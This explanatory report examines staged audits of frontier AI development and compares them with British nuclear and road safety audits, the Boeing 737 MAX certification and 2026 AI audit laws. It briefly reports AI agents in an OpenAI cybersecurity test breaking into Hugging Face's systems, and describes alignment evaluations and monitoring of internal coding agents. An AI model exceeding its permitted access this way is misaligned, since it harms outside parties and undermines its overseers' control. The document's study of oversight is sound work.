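# Staged regulatory audits of frontier AI development and follow-up on their recommendations

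## What a staged audit is and how a frontier model is developed

A staged audit is a series of independent examinations of a single project at set stages, such as design, construction and entry into service. At each stage after the first, the auditors also check what was done about their earlier recommendations. The method is used in large engineering projects, some of which have hold points that the builder may not pass until the regulator agrees. In artificial intelligence, the project is the development of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the audits take place before training, during training, at release and afterwards. Laws often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines them by performance, and includes any general-purpose system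 no more than a year behind the best.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for oversight during development, at deployment and after it. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that misuse of a widely available model is hard to prevent, and that models spread quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that outside checks on developers were still mostly security certificates and tests of particular model capabilities. It found little evidence that these checks covered a developer's governance or its adherence to its own safety rules.

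### Audits, evaluations and findings

In an audit, independent examiners with access to non-public information check a developer's systems and practices against a standard or the developer's own claims. Outsiders can rarely tell from published documents the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or left out a bad result, so Brundage and colleagues make deep access part of their definition.

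A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests what a model can or will do, for instance whether it can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Auditors use the results as evidence, but they also check things a score cannot settle, such as whether the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out and whether the company released the same version they tested. Auditors also have to look at the organisation, because a developer with excellent test results can still have a badly guarded data centre.

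A compliance audit establishes whether a developer follows the law or its own frontier AI framework, the published rules by which it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk from its models. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) report in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that twelve companies had such a framework in May 2025. An adequacy assessment examines whether the framework and the safeguards would be good enough if the developer followed them fully. A developer with a vague or lenient framework can pass every compliance audit, and the public will learn very little about risk from the result. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for checks against rules that a company has imposed on itself, and associate "audit" with legal duties, a more formal process and a higher level of assurance.

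Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible in January 2026.

A finding in an audit report is a deficiency, or a departure from the standard, that the auditors have identified. A recommendation is the change they propose to address it, and a corrective action is what the developer does in response. Closure is the recorded decision that the recommendation needs no further action, together with the evidence for that decision. Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding, rated medium, in which a developer's incident logs keep too little of each conversation for investigators to work out what happened,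 and routine deletion had removed key data before an investigation began. The auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. Management responds with a named owner and a due date, subject to legal review, but at that point the developer has not yet changed its logging.

### From the decision to train to the updates after release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by experts from many countries, divides development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. It helps an auditor to start earlier, with the plan, and to treat the company's internal use of the model as a separate stage, because both involve choices.

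Planning ends in a decision to train. Managers decide the size of the model, the chips and data it will need, and the security around it. Careful managers also decide which test results would make them stop. The resources to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to continue development, sale or use. Planning produces budgets, minutes of the board and its risk committee and, in some companies, a written statement of how much risk the board will accept. Gomez and colleagues suggest testing whether such papers matter by looking for an occasion when the framework stopped or changed a decision.

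Staff and contractors meanwhile collect, clean and filter the training data. An auditor can use their records of where the data came from and what was filtered out to check whether the filters removed what the company believes they removed. Published descriptions of training data are much less detailed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, names three earlier GPT models as sources of synthetic data, and describes most of the other data in general terms.

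In pre-training, the developer runs the data through the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that store what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model. Under the EU Code, developers are therefore expected to keep security controls in place until they publicly release the model or retire it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. During the run, managers decide whether to continue, alter or stop it. Afterwards they decide whether the resulting "base model" is worth developing further. The developer saves checkpoints, copies of the model at different points in training, and keeps a version history of the code and settings. An auditor with access to several checkpoints can see how an ability developed.

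Post-training prepares the base model for use. The developer trains it on chosen examples, or rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones (reinforcement learning), and alternates training with testing until the results are satisfactory. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from this step and from computing power used when the model runs. An auditor who looked only at the size of the pre-training run would therefore miss a good part of what a model can do.

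The main decision in this period is whether the model has crossed a danger threshold in the framework, and what to do if it has. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on expert assessments and a few days of tests, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework committed the company to pausing development at that threshold while it worked out further safeguards. The records to ask for here are the detailed test results, the raw logs of attempts to make the model misbehave, and the note of who decided what.

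Developers use many models internally, often to write code, before releasing them to customers, and must decide when that use may begin and who gets access. They describe these arrangements in a system card, a public account of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced alignment evaluations, tests of whether a model behaves as people intend, that could block internal use. Access to Astra models was then restricted for a period before they became more widely available to staff as coding agents, and a monitoring system pages people who can stop a task. This process leaves records in the form of access lists, alerts and evaluation results. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for how well it worked, and Gomez and colleagues note that internal use before release has largely gone without external assurance.

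At release, the developer decides about a whole system: the model, the filters and tools around it, and the people who may use it. Anthropic, another leading developer, released one trained model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners. An assessment of the trained model alone would not have covered this difference. Some developers publish the model's weights, and nobody can then recall the copies. The records from this stage are the system card, the fuller test reports behind it and, in a well-run company, a signed release decision.

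Development continues after release. Developers fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools and adjust its safeguards, and each time someone must decide whether this is a material change, one large enough to require a new assessment. Incident reports, usage logs and change logs provide the evidence. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three dates that month. The revisions corrected health-test scores distorted by a misconfiguration, added information on two further models, and added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Audit rules need to specify in advance whether additions such as an always-on agent count as material changes to the underlying model. New information from elsewhere can also change the assessed risk. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned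 models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Where one stage stops and the next starts

Developers do not work through these steps in order. OpenAI's training summary gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date of data collection for Astra, and by then the company's staff were already testing the model for dangerous cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on 28 August the company restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had held back. The run was one of those for future versions of Astra, and the company released the first version six days later. It would have been hard to set a date for an audit required "after training and before release".

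Experts also disagree on how many stages there are. Anderljung and colleagues use three. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, the British government's code on AI cyber security has five, the last of which covers retiring a system securely. These divisions are conventions, and a regulator who wants staged audits has to choose one and write it into a rule. A workable rule would list events that an outsider can recognise, such as the start of a training run above a given size, the first use of a checkpoint by staff outside the training team, the first access by customers, or a material change.

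Audits can instead follow a calendar, and Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months even in their most comprehensive option. A yearly audit is simple to enforce, but it would very likely have missed Astra, which OpenAI released 27 days after first warning publicly about its cyber abilities. Events are a better trigger in such a case, though a developer may be tempted to split one training run into two, or to call a large change a small one. Brundage and colleagues would combine the approaches: periodic deep audits of slow-moving matters such as governance; reviews after major training runs, releases and serious incidents; and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

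### Why auditors come early, and why they come back

A fault is usually easier to correct when it is found early. If a filter has failed to remove dangerous material from the training data, the developer can run a better filter before pre-training begins. Later, a full correction may mean repeating weeks or months of computation. The same applies to security faults. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then tightened the security of its research environments mid-development and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the stricter standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

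The company gave no cost figure, and nobody knows what the controls would have cost at the outset, so the episode illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it. Some faults are cheap to fix even when found late, because developers can often improve a released model by fine-tuning it without repeating pre-training. The case for early audits seems strongest for data, security and anything else that later steps depend on.

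Some facts can be observed only while they happen. An auditor can test a saved checkpoint months later, but can find out whether a monitoring system was running on a particular night, or how staff handled an alarm, only if someone logged it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI itself learned of the Hugging Face break-in only a week after it occurred. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues for auditing during development as well as after deployment, partly because outsiders often never learn of decisions that developers make along the way. Visits at set points solve only part of this problem, because auditors depend on the developer's logs between visits. A staged audit therefore needs both a timetable and a duty on the developer to keep records.

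Follow-up is needed because a recommendation changes nothing until someone acts on it, and the people who must act often have a release date to meet. They may also carry out the recommendation incorrectly, or fix only the instance the auditors found and leave others like it.

Suppose auditors visit a developer during pre-training and find that 60 staff accounts can copy checkpoints from the main storage cluster, although the developer's framework allows only 12 named people to do so. They recommend that the developer remove the extra accounts and require two people to approve any copy. The head of security agrees to do this within six weeks and reports on time that it is done. Before the model goes into internal use, the auditors return and try to copy a checkpoint using an ordinary account. They fail on the main cluster but succeed on a forgotten backup server, so the recommendation stays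 open. After the developer fixes the backup server, the auditors repeat the attempt, read a month of access logs, and close the recommendation, recording the date, the tests and the names of those who ran them. That is enough for a compliance audit, but someone assessing adequacy would also ask whether 12 people is too many when a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal the weights.

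## How staged audits work in physical engineering projects

Britain already uses staged audits for nuclear power stations and major roads. Its nuclear regulator can halt a project, but its road safety auditors can only recommend changes.

### Assessing a reactor before anyone builds it

Generic Design Assessment (GDA) is an examination of a reactor design that can take place before anyone has chosen a site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines safety and security, and the Environment Agency examines environmental effects. They began the first assessments in 2007. The process is voluntary and its result is not legally binding, so a company may apply for a site licence with a design that never went through it. Designers still take part, and pay ONR's costs, because a design is easier to change before construction starts and because investors want some assurance before they commit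 money.

ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) sets out three steps. In Step 1 (about a year), ONR and the designer agree what the assessment will cover, and the designer identifies where its documents fall short of British expectations. In Step 2 (about a year), ONR's specialists look for "showstoppers", flaws that could rule the design out of use in Britain. In Step 3 (about two years), they examine the detailed evidence. A full assessment covers 22 topics, from control systems to decommissioning, but the specialists read only a sample of the documents, concentrating where a weakness would be most serious.

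The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) holds a "readiness review" between steps. The designer assesses itself first, and people inside the company have to challenge that assessment. ONR then decides whether the last step is complete and whether it and the designer have the staff for the next one. It does not let some topics move ahead of others, because a conclusion about one often depends on another.

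During Step 2 the two sides agree a "design reference point", a date on which the designer freezes the list of documents that define the reactor. The safety case, the body of argument and evidence that the plant will be safe, must match that list exactly. The designer can still make changes, but it must grade each one by its effect on safety and security. ONR must agree before a significant late change enters the assessment. The designer also keeps a running list of the latest version of every document it has submitted. Without this clerical work, ONR could approve a reactor that the designer had already altered.

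ONR raises a "query" to request information, an "observation" to identify a possible shortfall that needs new work, and an "issue" to identify a serious shortfall that could prevent approval. The designer must answer observations and issues with a plan that describes the work and how long it will take. At the end of Step 3, ONR can confirm that the design is acceptable, refuse to do so, or give an interim confirmation, which lists significant problems that must be resolved before ONR will consider allowing safety-related construction. A confirmation is valid for ten years.

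Some questions remain open even after a full confirmation, because they depend on the site or the operator, or because the evidence will not exist until a manufacturer has designed a part in detail or engineers have tested the plant. ONR records the more important of these gaps as "assessment findings", gives each a unique reference, and requires whoever later holds the site licence to resolve them. A finding can therefore pass from the company that designed the reactor to another that will build and run it. The second company learns of the findings years in advance, but it must resolve questions it did not help to frame. For this reason, ONR encourages future operators to join the assessment, but it cannot require them to because they may not yet have chosen a reactor.

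The dates below come from the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations*, its public record of the assessments.

| Design | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| UK EPR (EDF and Areva) | 2007 | December 2012 |
| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | 2007 | March 2017, after a pause of several years |
| UK ABWR (Hitachi-GE) | January 2014 | December 2017 |
| UK HPR1000 (China General Nuclear and EDF) | January 2017 | January 2022 |
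| Rolls-Royce SMR | April 2022 | In Step 3 |

The assessment of the UK HPR1000 took five years, a year longer than ONR's indicative timetable. Of the four designs that have completed assessment, only the EPR is under construction in Britain, at Hinkley Point in Somerset and Sizewell in Suffolk.

The Rolls-Royce small modular reactor (SMR), designed to be built mostly from factory-made modules, entered Step 3 on 30 July 2024. ONR then expected the whole assessment to take 57 months and finish in December 2026. It will almost certainly finish later, because the Environment Agency consults the public before it decides, and its head of new nuclear work wrote in *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (July 2026) that the consultation would open in February 2027. In April 2026, Rolls-Royce SMR signed a contract with the government's own nuclear company to deliver Britain's first SMRs on Anglesey,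 which probably makes it harder for a regulator to refuse the design.

Ministers also want quicker decisions. In May 2026 the regulators announced that they were working towards two-year design assessments. By September they had told ministers what else they had changed or would change to speed up licensing, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

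### Hold points at Hinkley Point C

A nuclear site licence does not allow its holder to start building. ONR licensed NNB Generation Company, the EDF subsidiary responsible for Hinkley Point C, in November 2012, but did not consent to the first safety-related construction, a set of underground concrete galleries, until March 2017. According to ONR's *Hinkley Point C*, permission for the concrete base of the first reactor followed in November 2018. ONR's *Permission granted for next construction phase at Hinkley Point C* (2022) announced permission for the next large step, the bulk installation of mechanical and electrical equipment.

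The company building the nuclear plant divides construction and commissioning into stages separated by hold points, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) chooses which hold points also need its own permission. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2016) explains that these permissions continue through fuel delivery to first operation, and that ONR can add a hold point at any stage.

One example is the installation of the first reactor vessel, a steel container for the nuclear fuel that is about 13 metres long and weighs almost 500 tonnes. According to ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), ONR required formal consent partly because the French factory that made the vessel had a history of quality shortfalls, and because inspectors had learned of irregularities in the records of Japan Steel Works, which makes large forgings for reactors. The inspectors also wanted to publish their grounds for trusting a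 part whose failure the station could not withstand. Lifting the vessel into place mainly endangers the workers and the vessel itself, and ONR would probably not have required consent for that alone.

By April 2023 the company had drafted a list of what had to be in place before the vessel could leave its store, which later grew to 26 expectations. Staff assembled evidence for each and presented it to an internal panel at two meetings in July and August 2024. The company's internal nuclear regulator, which reviews the project's readiness separately, added three actions. A nuclear safety committee then spent 90 minutes on the hold point and supported releasing it. ONR staff observed the second panel meeting and the committee, read the minutes, and inspected the site and the crane themselves. When the company applied for consent in October 2024, 12 actions were still open. It promised to tell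 ONR as it closed each one, and ONR planned to issue its consent about a week before the move.

Recommendations from much earlier also fell due. Sixty-four findings from the design assessment were due by the time the vessel was installed. ONR agreed to defer 15 of them because the related work would now take place after installation, and was satisfied that the company had closed the other 49. The company had also listed 20 open points when the vessel left the factory in November 2022. Six were still open, and ONR accepted that the remaining work could wait until just before hot functional testing, a trial of the plant's systems during commissioning. The company had also kept a log of seven older commitments, most of them from before the 2012 licence, so that they would not be forgotten.

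Few organisations can track a commitment for more than 12 years, and the hold point gave everyone a reason to do so. But it was less strict than its name suggests, since nearly a quarter of the design findings were deferred past it. ONR reasonably explains that nobody in 2012 could have known the exact order of work a decade later, and its specialists checked that none of the open findings affected the installation. However, the published report gives the same reason for all 15 deferrals, so readers can't check whether it fits each one.

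### Road safety audits

Britain's motorways and trunk roads have a lighter system under the standard GG 119, the current version of which is National Highways' *Road safety audit* (2025). It applies to physical changes that affect how people use a road or the outcome of a collision, but not to like-for-like maintenance. The public body in charge of the road approves a team of at least two auditors, who are independent of the scheme's design, construction and operation.

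The team works at four stages:

- Stage 1 follows the preliminary design, often the last point at which the road's land requirements can change.
- Stage 2 follows the detailed design.
- Stage 3 comes when construction is complete, preferably before opening. The auditors visit together in daylight and again in the dark, and may drive, walk, cycle or ride a horse through the scheme.
- Stage 4 uses 12 months of collision data from after the opening. The auditors look for more crashes than expected, or for crashes with a common cause.

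For each problem, the auditors describe the place, the hazard and the kind of collision or injury it could cause. They then add a recommendation, which has to be proportionate and workable and may not include the words "consider" or "must". National Highways bans "must" because a designer could mistake the recommendation for an instruction.

The designers have to answer in writing. They can accept the problem and the recommendation, accept the problem but propose another solution, or reject both, and they must give reasons unless they accept everything. The public body also responds. The two then agree an action for each problem, make one of them responsible for it, and sign the report, ideally within a month of the audit. A table called the decision log lists each problem beside the responses and the agreed action.

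Suppose the auditors notice at stage 2 that a row of young trees will hide a warning sign once grown, and recommend planting the trees elsewhere. The designers agree that this is a hazard but would rather move the sign, and the public body agrees to that. At stage 3 the auditors check the sign, and if it is still behind the trees, they raise the problem again in their new report.

The system has gaps, however. The auditors cannot delay the opening of a road, and they receive the signed response only for information. The body that decides what to accept is often the one that wants the road built. Auditors must raise a problem again if the agreed action is unfinished, but they need not do so if both organisations rejected it. After stage 4, when the evidence consists of real crashes, GG 119 requires no written response. The system does reliably produce a written record, so if someone later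 dies at a junction that the auditors warned about, investigators can find out who rejected the warning and the reason they gave.

### What makes a physical project auditable

Both systems depend on features of the projects, and four of these features seem to matter most. Anyone planning staged audits of AI development needs to know which of the four it shares.

Engineers freeze a design after drawing it, but some changes always follow, and the agreed drawing is needed as a baseline for reporting them. At Hinkley Point, builders had trouble installing the ring that supports the reactor vessel, cut steel reinforcing bars to make room for it and changed the specification of some of the concrete. They had to record these departures in change requests and non-conformance reports, and ONR's inspectors spent months establishing whether the company had responded properly.

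Inspectors can also measure the built object against the drawing. ONR requires the licensee to show that it can make the finished plant match the safety case. Only the nuclear example supports this point, because National Highways expressly excludes from its audits any check that the builder followed the design. But inspectors cannot judge the toughness of a steel forging by looking at it, so they depend on tests and the manufacturer's records, which is why irregular paperwork in Japan mattered for the plant in Somerset. EDF installed the reactor vessel of another EPR, at Flamanville in Normandy, in January 2014. In April 2015 the French nuclear regulator announced that parts of the vessel's top and bottom contained too much carbon, which can make steel less tough. The regulator later allowed EDF to use the vessel on condition that it carried out extra inspections and eventually replaced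 the lid.

Construction is slow enough to allow time for review. More than two years passed between the Hinkley vessel leaving the factory and ONR's published decision on its installation, which left time to work through the open points. AI developers move much faster. Slowness also has drawbacks. In early 2022, Hinkley Point C was due to start generating in mid-2026, but by January 2024 EDF was forecasting 2029 at the earliest.

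A regulator can also stop the work at a physical event, such as the first pour of concrete, the lifting of a vessel or the arrival of fuel. Everyone on the site can see whether the event has happened, and reversing it would be expensive, so a regulator has most influence just beforehand, provided it has the legal power to refuse permission. The opening of a road is just as visible, yet GG 119 allows the stage 3 audit up to a month afterwards.

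### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners meet all four conditions, but American regulators still missed the fault that led to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spent about five years reviewing the aircraft, an update of an older model, and certified it in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly.

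American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, who act for the agency while the company pays them. The FAA at first kept many of the certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans to Boeing, according to a 2020 review by the US Transportation Department's inspector general. The delegated work eventually included the flight-control software MCAS.

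Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when two kinds of sensor agreed, and to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended the system to low speeds, where a single type of sensor could trigger it, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told investigators that they did not, so part of the FAA was assessing what would count as a superseded design in the British nuclear process.

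The training officials then agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a strong interest in keeping training short because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

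A September 2020 report by the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed pilots would react within about four seconds, and Boeing did not share the test pilot's result with the FAA. FAA specialists did see problems in other areas. Several wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against debris from a broken engine, but FAA managers sided with Boeing.

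The committee also described a failure to follow up on a known problem. Boeing learned in 2017 that a cockpit alert, meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed, did not work on most of the MAX fleet. It scheduled the fix for 2020 and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. The FAA was also slow to act. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

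A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other, so nobody could easily see what the whole system did. The panel did not conclude that delegation was wrong in itself. It recommended that regulators assess a modified aircraft as a whole instead of looking mainly at the parts that had changed, and that FAA specialists deal directly with the company's engineers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, wanted manufacturers to test their assumptions about pilots in a cockpit where several alarms sound at once.

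Congress turned some of this into law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems such as MCAS. The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.

The reforms did not stop Boeing from delivering a defective aircraft. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight over Oregon. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. Workers there had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the bolts. Boeing's procedures required workers to record the removal, which would have triggered an inspection, but nobody did.

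## Who carries out the audits and what regulators can compel

The FAA left much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Legislators who want audits of frontier AI developers must similarly decide how far to rely on the industry, and they have four main options.

The government can send its own inspectors, as the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does for reactors. These inspectors do not depend on the developer for income, and they can hold security clearances. But they are hard to recruit, because people who understand frontier models can usually earn far more at the companies they would inspect.

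Alternatively, each developer can choose and pay a private auditor, as most companies do to have their accounts checked. This is quick to set up, but the auditor's next contract depends on the client. A government can reduce this conflict of interest by licensing auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO must show a public body that it is competent and independent, and it can lose its licence, but the developer still chooses which IVO to hire.

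Finally, the government can assign an auditor to each developer and pay the fee from a levy on the industry, so that developers cannot choose a lenient auditor. No American AI law works this way. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, since it lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

### What nine other industries do

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked at who designs audits, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine high-risk fields, mostly in the United States. The fields included the certification of civil aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, approval of medical software, audits of company accounts and the authorisation of radio devices.

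The comparison led to a three-step rule for choosing auditors. The regulator first asks how critical the audit is. An audit is critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are poorly understood, the information is sensitive, or a developer's claims are expensive to verify. Critical audits need the most independent auditors, either a public body or auditors it appoints. For less critical audits, efficiency matters more, so the regulator asks who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them fastest. It then assigns each part of the audit to the body that fits best.

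In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three parts of an audit. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only judge the auditors. Public bodies tend to do more of the work in concentrated markets, where there are few companies to inspect.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private auditors could review governance and security and run tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, government scientists might examine a model's weights to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, while a private firm checks that the developer's risk committee met before release.

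Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for audits, about as many as for nuclear safety or the life sciences. They call the figure a rough first approximation, and it depends on the size of the industry, which has grown a great deal since 2024.

A larger limitation is that the study describes who audits in each field but does not measure whether the audits work. It assumes that an arrangement suited to an industry's conditions will be effective. Yet in aviation, its example of heavy public involvement, Boeing largely certified the 737 MAX itself. The three-step rule is therefore a reasonable guide to where public authority is needed, but it does not show how a government can avoid losing that authority.

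### The law in December 2026

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. California regulates the auditors but does not make developers hire them. Congress is considering a more ambitious bill, and the EU relies mainly on its own regulator. The table lists the two upper tiers of the federal bill separately because their audits differ.

| Law and status | Who is covered | Who audits | How often | What is judged | Sanctions |
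|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: enacted, audits from 2028 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with yearly revenue over $500 million | Private auditor hired by the developer | Yearly | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: enacted | Auditors | Registered auditors, some of them IVOs | No required audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | Removal from the register, referral for enforcement |
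| FRONTIER Act, large developers: bill | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in 36 months | Private auditor hired by the developer | Yearly | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers: bill | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion in 36 months | Licensed IVO hired by the developer, as well as the yearly auditor | At least every six months, and after some changes | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
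| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: in force | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | AI Office or its appointed experts; outside evaluators under the Code | When the AI Office decides; before release under the Code | Compliance and systemic risk | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |

**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York already had safety laws for large developers, but neither required an audit. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor reports whether the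 developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures, recommends improvements and assesses the developer's internal controls.

This is a compliance audit. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including security and the risks of internal use, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. Developers must provide all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, but they may restrict note-taking and copying, and the auditor has no express right to question staff or test systems. Developers must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. State officials who ask for the report also receive a redacted version, so they may be unable to check the passages that matter most.

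The attorney general enforces the Act through civil penalties. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $300 million for the same developer.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out audits of compliance with the state's AI rules after 1 January 2029 to register. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep reports for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state designates qualified auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers have some incentive to use IVOs, because a court may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, if someone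 sues over harm caused by a model.

On 18 September, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up the process. The state must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. The summary gives two dates for opening the auditor register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also asked state officials to work with national experts and make recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether IVOs should verify developers' frameworks and risk assessments, whether to place IVO staff inside the companies, and whether to require a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

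Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its duties would apply to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and would increase as the company grows. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also need a framework and a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would also need continuous assessment by an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

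As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the IVO carry out an adequacy assessment, judging whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Financial auditors don't make this kind of judgment. To apply the standard literally, a private firm would have to estimate benefits such as faster drug discovery and weigh them against a small chance of thousands of deaths. Reasonable people would disagree on the answer even if they agreed on all the test results. The Under Secretary could narrow the question by regulation, and would probably need to do so.

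The bill gives auditors better access than Illinois does. Both the compliance auditor and the IVO could see records and systems and speak to staff. The IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it could examine. The government could demand the full report and the supporting evidence.

The bill has not come to a vote. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with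 little human involvement.

Obernolte still hopes an AI bill from the summer will pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill described there would create a Commerce Department standards centre with $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act as introduced contains no such centre, so he probably meant a different bill.

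The two versions of the FRONTIER Act also differ on state law. The original would stop states from imposing new audit, disclosure or incident-reporting duties on developers to deal with catastrophic risk, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the Illinois, California and New York laws as targets. Under that version, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit. Trahan's new version would override only less strict state laws.

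The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents do not settle whether a developer complies, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026. The Act does not require regular outside audits.

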